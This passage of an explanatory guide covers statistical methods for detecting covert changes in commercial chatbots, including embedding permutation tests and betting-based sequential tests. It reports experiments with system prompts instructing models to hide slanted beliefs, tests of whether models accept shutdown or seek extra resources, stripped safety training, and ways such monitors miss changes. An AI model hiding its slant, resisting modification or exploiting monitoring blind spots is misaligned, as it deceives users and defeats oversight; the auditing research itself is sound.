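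But 20 answers to one question are not 20 independent pieces of evidence about a topic. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, warns that treating repeated answers as independent understates the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the number of questions, *n*, from the number of answers to each, *K*. For the example, the smallest detectable change is

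2.8 × √((ω² + 2 × 0.25/*K*)/*n*),

where ω is the standard deviation of the questions' true movements. If all ten questions move equally, ω is zero and the result is again 14 points. If some move much more than others, the detectable average change is larger.

| Design, with 200 answers in total | All questions move equally | Movements vary by 20 points (ω = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, 20 answers each | 14 points | 23 points |
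| 20 questions, 10 answers each | 14 points | 19 points |
| 40 questions, 5 answers each | 14 points | 17 points |

These figures are slightly optimistic, because an auditor with ten questions can only estimate ω roughly. In Kaplan's data, correlation between rewordings of the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by a factor of 0.9 to 3. In the example, a factor of 3 would raise the detectable change from 14 points to 14 × √3, or about 24 points.

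Asking more questions would help, but collecting fewer answers to each would make it harder to see which question's answers had changed. With 20 answers per question in each round, the answers to a single question have to shift by about 44 points for the change to be detectable at 80% power, and with five they would have to shift by nearly 90.

Whether clustering matters also depends on the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between the noise in repeated answers to one question and the noise due to which questions were chosen. The auditor only has to allow for the first to claim that the chatbot now answers these ten questions differently, but has to allow for both to claim that it now treats immigration differently. In either case, asking the same questions in both rounds helps, because any lasting difference between the questions cancels out.

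Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" 70% of the time, and an edit reduces this to 55%. At temperature 0, the model answers "yes" both before and after the edit, so the auditor misses the change.

### How much an unchanged model varies

The 14-point figure also depends on the assumption that an unchanged model behaves the same way every week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested this assumption with a pinned version of GPT-4o. From August to October 2025, they sent it the same physics question ten times every three hours and collected 6,930 answers. The average score showed no trend over the three months, but it rose and fell in daily and weekly rhythms, which accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. At their extremes,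 the combined rhythms moved the score by 14% of its full range.

Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers save computing power when their servers are busy, but they did not test this. They used only one question, about batteries and light bulbs, so it is unclear whether political answers have similar rhythms. Spreading the collection evenly over a full week, as they recommend, is still an easy precaution. In the running example, it means collecting about 343 answers a day. Collecting at the same hours on the same weekday would also prevent a regular rhythm from being mistaken for a change. Spreading the collection also catches some short changes, though a 16-hour one like Grok's would affect only about 19 of a topic's 200 answers.

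Chatbots' answers also vary with how the auditor presents the questions. Vasilyev had five chatbot configurations rate 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Two runs with identical prompts on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the order of the 40 actions, which changed daily, since one more day of news could hardly change a judgement of an old policy. Asking each question in its own chat avoids this order effect.

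To measure ordinary variation in the running example, the auditor could collect eight weekly rounds before trying to detect anything. Random sampling alone would give one topic's share a standard deviation of about 3.5 points between rounds. If the standard deviation across the eight rounds is 5 points instead, the difference between two rounds has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 points, and the smallest detectable change rises from 14 points to 20. Eight rounds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with an error of about 25%, but pooling topics that vary by similar amounts makes the estimate more precise.

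A baseline can also contain a real change that nobody noticed. Vasilyev found that the services changed three times during the month, with little or no trace in the interface. One change shifted Mistral's ratings from the middle of the month. An auditor who used that month to estimate Mistral's ordinary variation would have set the limit too high and missed later changes. Auditors should therefore plot the baseline rounds and look for steps before calculating anything from them.

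### Who the model thinks is asking

Models also adapt to the apparent politics of the person asking. In April 2026 Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models survey questions through an API, sometimes adding a sentence first, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Without such a sentence, the models' answers to the 500 questions that most divide American voters were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. With the conservative sentence, this fell to 14–43%. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%, a smaller shift, partly because the share was already high.

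The models also associated the plain question with a particular kind of asker, so it was not neutral. When asked who had probably sent it, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear, they chose the option favoured by Democrats 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the left lean found in ordinary audits comes from models adjusting their answers to suit the auditor.

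The opening sentence might instead work as an instruction to answer as a Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel think this cannot be the whole explanation, partly because the models that began furthest left moved furthest right. That argument is weak, since models would show the same pattern if they all gave typical Republican answers when told to. For detecting change, the size of the effect matters more than the explanation, because one added sentence can move answers more than many of the changes an auditor hopes to find. On the 30 most divisive questions, politically neutral descriptions of the asker, such as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American", shifted the answers less than a tenth as much as the conservative sentence did.

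Keeping the asker the same in every round makes the rounds comparable, but it can hide a change that affects only some users. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a question. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Timoneda reports that a single average score would have missed this change.

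A chatbot's memory can supply similar clues without the user mentioning politics. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an experiment on 160 American ChatGPT users just before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension submitted the same questions through each user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) without being told the memory setting.

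An answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the slant came mostly from emphasis. These results are preliminary, and the average effect is too small to detect reliably in the running example. But memory could create an apparent trend if an auditor left it on, because each week's political questions would add to the information the chatbot stored about the account.

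In the running example, the auditor therefore turns memory off, uses a new temporary chat for every question, and keeps the account's name, location and subscription the same. Some clues remain, because models can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. Cen and colleagues left chatbots out of their study partly because they would have needed new accounts every day to keep one round from influencing the next.

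All 2,400 answers are responses to an asker who reveals no politics. A smaller additional set can use one liberal and one conservative asker, with wording that never changes. Dividing the existing 20 answers among the three askers instead would save money, but it would raise the smallest detectable change for each asker on a topic from 14 points to about 24.

### A calibrated instrument

Published comparisons of models often report that a rate has changed, but not how much that rate varies when nothing has changed. In Kaplan's method, published in October 2026, before using a set of questions, the auditor checks that it gives the same result twice for the same model and works out the smallest difference it can detect.

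The method measures dispositions (stable tendencies in a model's behaviour), not political positions. One set of questions tests whether the model turns down chances to gain resources or access that its task does not require. Another tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Both sets have 30 questions, each worded in six ways, for 180 prompts per set. A third set contains 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model classifies each reply, and the reading is the percentage classified as aligned, or well behaved. When this model reclassified 600 replies, it gave 98.5% of them the same label.

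In the null test, Kaplan asked an unchanged model every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions and settings of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two readings for the first set of questions typically differed by about 3 points. The test wrongly indicated a change in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the 5% expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions improves precision more than a better classifier would.

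The smallest change that the method detects 80% of the time depends on the model and the questions. It was between about 3 and 11 points on the first two sets, and between 11 and 23 on the harmful requests, a set of only 35 questions. It was smallest for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, because it then gave the aligned answer to the first set about 95% of the time and had little room to vary. That high rate also meant that the method could hardly detect an improvement in that model. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

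Kaplan then trained copies of the models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers to create changes of known strength. The table shows the effect on Qwen's reading for the first set, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
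| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the method detected nothing until 90% of the training answers were harmful, even though the copy trained on 75% harmful answers had moved by 30 points with reasoning off. An auditor who tests a chatbot only in its slower "thinking" mode could therefore miss a large change that users of the faster mode would see. Averaging can also hide a change. In an earlier trial, the overall score across seven dispositions fell by only 2.6 points, within the noise, while the score for declining extra resources fell by about 18. Because Kaplan chose what to study further after seeing that result, the main experiments used newly written questions.

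Kaplan did not test closed models or updates made by a provider. The models ran on rented servers under Kaplan's control, yet readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers. An auditor of a commercial chatbot controls neither the servers nor the hidden instructions, so the null test would have to run for several weeks before anyone could rely on a resolution of 3 points.

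## Comparing two batches of answers for a shift in meaning

Once the auditor has a baseline, they test whether a new week's answers differ from it by more than chance would explain. Scoring which side each answer takes can reveal only the changes that the scorer looks for. Kröger and Barkett use a more general test, which compares the overall meaning of two batches of answers. They took it from Prompt Detective, a method in Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues' *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025). That method is designed to help a company find out whether another service has copied its system prompt, by comparing answers produced under that prompt with the other service's answers. Kröger and Barkett instead compare one service's answers from two periods. If the answers differ, the provider may have changed something.

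### How the test works

The test relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, that represent texts. A separate program, called an embedding model, produces these lists and gives similar ones to texts with similar meaning. If we picture each list as an arrow, the cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when their arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

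In the running example, each topic has 10 questions, with 20 answers to each in the baseline week and 20 in the new week. For one topic, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Turn all 400 answers into embeddings, 200 from each week.
2. Average the 200 embeddings from each week, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages.
3. For each question, pool its 40 embeddings and deal them at random into two new groups of 20, ignoring the week they came from.
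4. Average the two new batches of 200 and calculate their cosine similarity.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 1,000. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the similarity is as low as the real one or lower.

Statisticians call this a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the week an answer arrived should not matter, and the real batches should look like the shuffled ones. Suppose the real cosine similarity is 0.990, while all 1,000 shuffles give values between 0.996 and 0.999. The two averages are very close, but no shuffle moved them that far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The formula in step 5 would give a p-value of exactly zero. Counting the real arrangement as one of the shuffles gives a more sensible 1/1,001.

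Kröger and Barkett raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05. About 5% of comparisons will then raise an alarm even if nothing has changed, so an auditor who tests 12 topics every week needs a further correction.

The auditor shuffles within each question because answers about border fences differ from answers about asylum law in any week. Shuffling all 400 answers together would give some batches extra answers to one question, which would make chance differences larger and a real change harder to detect.

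### A shuffle small enough to count

In this simplified example, each embedding has only two numbers. The first is high when an answer stresses public safety, and the second is high when it stresses personal freedom. (The numbers in real embeddings have no such labels.) The auditor asks the same question four times each week. In the first week, all four answers have the embedding (1, 0). In the second week, one answer has the embedding (1, 0) and three have (0, 1). The weekly averages are (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75), and their cosine similarity is 0.32.

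There are 70 ways to divide these eight answers into two groups of four. The result depends only on how many of the three "freedom" answers are in the first group.

| "Freedom" answers in the first group | Number of ways | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 3 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 1 or 2 | 60 | 0.89 |

Ten of the 70 arrangements give a similarity as low as the real one, so the p-value is 10/70, or 0.14. Three of the four answers changed sides, but this is too little evidence for an alarm. If a second question shows exactly the same change, shuffling the answers to each question separately gives 70 × 70 = 4,900 arrangements, of which 50 are as extreme as the real one. The p-value falls to 0.01 because the test combines evidence from both questions.

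### Three experiments with simulated changes

Kröger and Barkett wrote the system prompts themselves instead of waiting for a provider to change one. They collected one batch of answers under a neutral prompt and another under a biased one. In some control tests, both batches used the same prompt. GPT-4o wrote five open questions for each experiment.

In the first experiment, the researchers added a religious or secular worldview to a short neutral prompt, for example "You are a Christian who believes in the divinity of Jesus". They used 20 worldviews and 20 ways of phrasing the instruction, none of which told the model to hide its outlook. The questions were about religion, such as what role religious leaders should play in a crisis.

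The second experiment made the model sympathetic to one of 20 political controversies. Most were conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA staged the Moon landing, though a few were real scandals. The prompts told the model to let this sympathy influence its answers without stating it. The questions covered general topics, such as economic inequality and schools, and never mentioned the controversies. In the third experiment, Kröger and Barkett altered the much longer system prompt of Grok 4.

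The miss rate in the table is the share of real changes that raised no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of controls that raised an alarm. For GPT-4o in the first experiment, the miss rate is 4/(73 + 4), or 5.2%, and the false-alarm rate is 1/(22 + 1), or 4.3%.

| Experiment | Model | True alarms | Misses | Correct passes | False alarms | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
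| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 | 4 | 22 | 1 | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 | 4 | 22 | 1 | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 | 1 | 22 | 1 | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 | 0 | 37 | 1 | 0% | 2.6% |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 1 | 37 | 1 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Altered Grok prompt | Grok 4 | 37 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

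Overall, the test missed 10 of 454 changes (2.2%) and raised 5 false alarms in 196 controls (2.6%). At a threshold of 0.05, about ten false alarms would be expected. The individual rates are much less certain. For example, one false alarm in 23 controls is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 22%.

Hiding the belief did not make it harder to detect. The test missed 1 of the 186 conspiracy prompts and 9 of the 231 religious ones. Several conspiracy prompts also changed the model's tone, for instance by asking it to "respond delicately" or in "refined, subtle tones", so the test may have detected the tone instead of the belief. A control prompt that asked for the same tone without the conspiracy would have separated the two, but Kröger and Barkett did not include one.

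They also do not report how many answers they collected per question, how many shuffles they ran or which embedding model they used. An auditor therefore cannot work out from the results how many answers are enough.

### What one altered Grok prompt can show

xAI had published the Grok 4 prompt, and Kröger and Barkett rewrote it by hand to favour a conservative Christian worldview. They added one instruction, to prefer answers in line with traditional values and "Judeo-Christian ethics", and slanted four existing ones. They then ran 50 tests, 37 with the altered prompt and 13 controls, and every result was correct.

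All 37 alarms concern the same pair of prompts, so they show that the test detects this edit reliably, with a miss rate probably below 8%, but not how often it would detect other edits to a long prompt. This edit was also substantial, and one of the five questions in the Grok experiment, about prayer in schools, was close to the worldview that the researchers had added. By contrast, an xAI employee added only a single line about Musk and Trump in February 2025, and none of the five questions would have touched on it. Kröger and Barkett could not test the prompt behind the "white genocide" replies of May 2025 because xAI never published it.

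The unaltered prompt contained xAI's July 2025 instructions on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims, so it was not entirely neutral either. The test compares a model only with its own past, so an auditor whose baseline began after xAI added those instructions would have treated the resulting answers as normal.

### Alarms about changes that do not matter

The controls in these experiments used identical prompts, so the false-alarm rate doesn't measure how often harmless edits set off the test. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this problem. Levin and colleagues had found that even typing errors in a system prompt can set off the test, though such errors are unlikely to change a model's position on anything important.

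Later experiments in *AgentProv* (2026) give some idea of how often this happens. Wang, Zhao and colleagues added three harmless system prompts to each of five small open models without changing their weights. The prompts were a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. A test based on embeddings, but different from Prompt Detective, raised an alarm in 3 of the 15 cases. Two tests that compare the literal tokens of the answers raised alarms in 10 and 8. Embeddings therefore seem to filter out some superficial changes, but 3 in 15 is 20%, four times the rate that the threshold is supposed to allow.

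A change of style can also hide what the auditor wants to measure. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, tried to recognise copied system prompts from the embeddings of 288,000 answers. On a task with short, structured answers, their method ranked a copy as more similar to the original than an unrelated prompt 97.8% of the time. When they added one sentence asking for a formal tone, this fell to 54.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A provider who asked for more formal answers could presumably cause a similar shift in an auditor's data without changing the model's position on any issue.

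Collecting more answers makes this problem worse, because a larger sample can reveal a smaller difference. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked the open model Llama 3 8B whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, then asked again in trivially different wording. The share of "yes" answers rose from 87% to 95%. With enough answers, a standard test will detect such a difference even if it has no practical importance.

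Acharyya and colleagues suggest collecting answers for a set of harmless variants and raising an alarm only if the new answers differ from all of them by more than a chosen margin. An auditor could adapt this by adding harmless system prompts at the endpoint and measuring how much the answers change. A larger set of variants prevents more false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real change. Acharyya and colleagues worked out their test only for yes-or-no answers.

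Time can also cause false alarms. The shuffle treats all 40 answers to a question as interchangeable, which is reasonable if the auditor collects both batches together, as in a simulation. In real monitoring the batches are a week apart, and Tschisgale and Wulff found that even an unchanged model's answers can vary over time.

The auditor can check the test on the eight baseline weeks in the running example. These form 28 pairs, and if the test works as intended, one or two pairs should give a p-value below 0.05. If eight do, the test is flagging ordinary variation as change, and the auditor needs a stricter threshold.

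### What averaging can hide

Prompt Detective reduces each batch to one average, so opposite movements can cancel out. Suppose that in the two-number example, all 20 answers to a question balance safety and freedom equally and have the embedding (0.71, 0.71). After an edit, ten answers stress only safety, (1, 0), and ten stress only freedom, (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as before, so the cosine similarity is 1. The test detects no change, although every answer has become one-sided.

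Opposite shifts are less likely to cancel out when they concern different subjects. Grok's answers in July 2025 moved right on the economy and left on social issues, but a shift on taxes and a shift on abortion probably affect different parts of an embedding. More often, unchanged answers dilute a shift. If the answers to only one of ten questions change, the shift in the overall average, relative to chance variation, is √10 (about 3.2) times smaller than in a test of that question alone.

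Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, shuffle in the same way but use a measure called energy distance instead of comparing averages. For each question, they double the average distance between an earlier and a later answer, then subtract the average distance between two earlier answers and the average distance between two later ones. In the example above, the result is about 1.53 − 0 − 0.71 = 0.82, whereas two batches from an unchanged model would give roughly zero. Leshin and colleagues add up the results for all questions, so a movement on one question cannot cancel a movement on another. *Laplacian U-Processes for Multiple Change-Point Detection in Dependent Text Networks* (2026) makes the same point about a closely related measure, which can detect any lasting difference that the embeddings capture.

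Leshin and colleagues tested their method on models they ran themselves. It detected a different model family, a newer version, different server software and reduced numerical precision at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. They did not test an edited system prompt, and they used answers of only a few tokens, which are too short to show much about framing.

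### Why distance is a poor measure of opinion

Even a better statistic depends on what the embeddings represent, and most embedding models represent a text's subject and wording better than its opinion. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) describe a statement that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. An embedding model scored its similarity to a copy that reversed both points at 0.87, and its similarity to a differently worded statement that agreed with it at 0.82. The researchers built 875 such sets and tested four widely used models. The best model placed the agreeing statement closer than the reversed one 48% of the time, and the worst did so 6% of the time.

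The permutation test can still detect a reversal of opinion if it has enough answers. A similarity of 0.87 means the embeddings still differ, and if every answer switches from "legal" to "illegal", they all move in much the same way. But the size of the movement is not a reliable measure of importance, since a harmless rewrite can move the embeddings further than a complete change of position. If only a few answers change sides, the test could easily miss the shift among ordinary differences in wording.

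Training an embedding model to distinguish opinions can make it worse at distinguishing subjects. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested models on finding arguments for or against a claim. With the best model, 39.7% of the arguments returned were on the wrong side. Further training reduced this to 2%, but on another set of arguments, the share that took the right side but were about the wrong subject rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, a problem they call "topical collapse". A monitor built on such a model might report no change when the subject had changed.

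The result doesn't show the direction of a change, whichever embedding model the auditor uses. Swapping the two batches gives exactly the same cosine similarity, so a p-value of 0.001 is equally compatible with a move to the left, a move to the right or a switch from paragraphs to bullet points. To find the direction, the auditor has to read the answers or score them separately.

One advantage of the lack of direction is that the auditor need not guess in advance what will change. In May 2025, for example, a control topic on sport would have shown a large shift as soon as Grok's answers about baseball began to discuss South Africa.

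### Proposed remedies and later work

Kröger and Barkett suggest using established tests of political or moral leaning to distinguish changes of position from changes of wording. However, they doubt that these tests are sensitive enough and think running them often would cost too much. They call for comparison methods that ignore superficial variation, and for shared datasets of known manipulations for comparing those methods. Monitoring should also cover retraining and changes to search, which their experiments left out.

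In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Arbabi and Kerschbaum use two stages to reduce computation. An embedding test first finds unusual answers, and a language model then scores features such as evasiveness, refusal and framing. They compare a chatbot with other companies' models instead of with its own past behaviour. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service differed significantly from the other models, while the version hosted by Amazon did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither version differed significantly. Because the difference appeared on only one of the two subjects, a general difference in style would not explain it.

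Arbabi and Kerschbaum also retrained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek and Claude, with DeepSeek's share ranging from 25% to 100%. As DeepSeek's share rose, the copies' answers moved further from those of other models, by both the embedding measure and the judge's scores. This suggests that embeddings can reveal changed weights as well as changed prompts, though the experiment did not directly test Kröger and Barkett's method.

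Choosing better questions can also make the test more sensitive. Chen and colleagues found that the system prompt explained 43% of the variation in their similarity measure for mathematical word problems, where models write out their reasoning. It explained less than 2% for a general-knowledge test in which most questions have one standard answer. Their prompts set the model different tasks, so an ideological edit would probably have a smaller effect. They improved their results by keeping only the questions whose answers differed most between two prompts. Before collecting a baseline, an auditor could select questions in the same way by testing the endpoint with one neutral and one slanted prompt.

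In the running example, the auditor could run the embedding test on all 12 topics every week and pay for a judge only where the test raises an alarm. A change of opinion too small to affect the embeddings would then never reach the judge. Sending the judge a small random sample from the other topics each week would catch some of these changes.

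## Repeating the test without piling up false alarms

In the running example, the auditor runs the embedding test on 12 topics every week, which makes 12 × 52 = 624 tests a year. At the 5% level, a model that never changes will set off about 31 false alarms a year. If the topics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. More frequent checks produce more false alarms. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour, and a 5% threshold would have produced about 227 false alarms a day.

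### Stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false alarm in a year at 5%, the auditor raises an alarm only when p is at most 0.05/624, or about 0.00008. With *N* shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*N* + 1), so each test needs at least 12,479 shuffles.

Shuffling stored embeddings takes only computing time, and the auditor can save much of it by using a method by Besag and Clifford that stops as soon as enough shuffles look as extreme as the real data. In an ordinary week, this takes relatively few shuffles. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) generalises the method.

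The loss of sensitivity is more serious. For an 80% chance of detection, a topic's answers had to shift by 14 points at the 5% level, but they have to shift by about 24 points at the corrected level. If the share of answers favouring one side rises from 50% to 60%, the chance of an alarm in a given week is now under 3%.

A Bonferroni correction also requires the auditor to fix the number of tests in advance. An auditor who gets a p-value of 0.07 is tempted to collect another 200 answers and test again, and each extra test raises the risk of a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect on a language model that grades another model's answers. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every new grade, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

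### Testing by betting

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) describes a test that stays valid however often the auditor checks the results. The test measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and repeatedly bets that the model has changed. If the model has not changed, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large gain is evidence of a change.

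In each round, the baseline model and the current model get the same prompt. A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1 on some behaviour, such as toxicity. Call the baseline model's score *b* and the current model's score *b′*. The test tries to reject the null hypothesis that the distance between the two models' score distributions is at most ε. The auditor chooses this tolerance, which is the amount of change to accept without raising an alarm and can be zero.

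A small neural network, φ, places the bets. It turns each score into a number between −½ and ½ and tries to give higher numbers to scores typical of the baseline model. The betting score for the round is

*S* = (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*)) / e^ε.

Each round multiplies the gambler's wealth by *S*. The test raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, so a 5% risk gives a threshold of 20. The network trains on each round's scores only after betting on them, so it cannot fit its bets to the results. Its limited output range keeps *S* above zero, so the gambler never loses everything.

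Suppose the tolerance is zero and an answer scores 1 if it favours one side of an issue and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the network has learned to give 0.1 to a score of 0 and −0.1 to a score of 1, which amounts to a bet on a move towards that side. If the old answer scores 0 and the new one scores 1, wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. In the opposite case it is multiplied by 0.8, and if the scores are equal it stays the same.

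If the model's share has risen from 50% to 60%, 100 prompts produce on average 30 gains, 20 losses and 50 ties. These multiply wealth by 1.2³⁰ × 0.8²⁰, or about 2.7, which is growth of roughly 1% per prompt. If nothing has changed, gains and losses are equally common and the average multiplier is exactly 1.

### Why frequent looks do no harm

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality (1939). If wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and is not expected to grow, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

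To see why, imagine 1,000 gamblers who each start with 1 unit, bet that a model has changed when it hasn't, and stop if they reach 20 units. No bet is favourable, so their expected total never rises above 1,000 units. If more than 50 gamblers were expected to reach 20, their expected winnings alone would push the total above 1,000. So at most 50, or 5%, can be expected to reach it. This limit already allows for each gambler checking their total after every bet, so frequent checks don't add to the risk of a false alarm.

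The same argument works with a tolerance, ε. Richter and colleagues define distance as the largest average advantage, φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*), that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1.

With 12 topics, the auditor still has to correct for the number of topics, but not for the number of weeks. A threshold of 12 × 20 = 240 for each topic keeps the overall risk at 5%. The auditor can also average the 12 fortunes and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that the average needs no further correction, even if the topics are related. Averaging raises an alarm at least as early as the separate thresholds do, because one topic at 240 brings the average to 20, and several smaller gains can add up to the same result.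 But it does not identify which topics changed.

### How long a detection takes

If wealth grows by 1% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 301 prompts, since 1.01³⁰¹ ≈ 20. At 200 answers per topic a week, this takes a week and a half. Reaching the stricter threshold of 240 takes about 551 prompts, or just under three weeks. Because the betting test carries evidence over from one week to the next, it can detect the move from 50% to 60%, which a single corrected weekly test would almost certainly miss. These times are best-case averages, since the network needs time to learn which way to bet.

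A tolerance slows detection. With ε at 0.005, each multiplier is divided by about 1.005, so growth of 1% per prompt falls to about 0.5%, and wealth takes about 605 prompts to reach 20. With ε at 0.01, wealth would shrink slightly with every prompt and the test would probably never raise an alarm.

### Experiments on toxicity

Richter and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, three small open models trained to avoid harmful answers. They removed this safety training by training each model further on 50,000 unsafe replies, saving ten versions of each along the way. They then gave the original and altered versions prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and scored the answers with Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater.

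With no tolerance, α at 5% and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected the Llama versions closest to the original in almost 80% of 48 runs. More distant versions needed fewer prompts. In the running example, 2,000 prompts on one topic would take ten weeks, and the test would still miss the smallest of these changes in about one run in five.

To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. They also ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical method, on the same data after every batch.

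| Model | False alarms, betting test | False alarms, repeated standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 of 24 runs | 2 of 24 runs |
| Mistral | 0 of 24 runs | 0 of 24 runs |
| Gemma | 0 of 24 runs | 2 of 24 runs |

These results agree with the theory, but a difference of three runs could easily be due to chance. Li's streams are much stronger evidence against repeating an ordinary test.

### Choosing a tolerance

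Richter and colleagues next tried two ways of choosing the tolerance, ε. In the first, an imagined regulator wants to know whether harmless-looking training has made a model more toxic. The researchers trained Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as translation and writing code. They set the strictest tolerance at 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only sampling settings such as temperature. At low tolerances, the test detected all five versions in every run of up to 4,000 prompts. It detected a version less often as the tolerance approached that version's estimated distance from the original.

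All five versions were more toxic on average than the original. The most toxic had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and rewrite sentences. It was more toxic than a version of Llama 3 deliberately trained to refuse less.

In the second case, a developer wants an alarm only if translation quality changes by more than it would if users worded their requests differently. The researchers measured quality as overlap with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding examples to the prompt raised Llama 3's average from 0.168 to 0.176, and they set ε to the corresponding distance, 0.0072. They then replaced Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that averaged 0.297. The test detected the replacement after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs.

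With larger models, the same procedure produced no alarms. Adding examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 70B's average from 0.079 to 0.121, which gave a much larger tolerance of 0.0604. Aya-23-35B averaged 0.123, and in ten runs of up to 600 prompts the test never distinguished it from Llama without examples. This was correct by the developer's own standard, but the outcome depends heavily on the reference chosen for ε.

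The distance is also hard to measure. Richter and colleagues' estimates for the more heavily altered Llama versions kept rising with more data, up to the full set of prompts. A tolerance of 0.005 is therefore meaningful only for a particular network and number of prompts. A political auditor could set the tolerance to the distance that harmless system prompts cause, but would have to measure that distance separately for each topic.

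### Using the test from outside a company

Richter and colleagues could ask the original model a new question at any time. An outside auditor usually has only stored answers, because the provider has replaced the original model. The eight baseline weeks in the running example contain 1,600 answers per topic. If each new answer must be paired with a different old one, the stored answers run out after another eight weeks.

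Reusing stored texts can break the guarantee. A stored sample always differs slightly from the model's true average, and a gambler who learned that difference could keep winning even if the model never changed. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing each new text with the average of a fixed stored set, which the gambler may not look at when choosing bets. The mathematical guarantee holds only as the stored set becomes very large, but in the paper's experiments 30 texts were enough to control false alarms.

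The test also needs a function that scores the behaviour, and it can miss a change that appears only on rare prompts. Random errors in the scores matter less. When Richter and colleagues added noise to the toxicity ratings, the test took longer but eventually reached the same detection rate.

### A change after a long quiet spell

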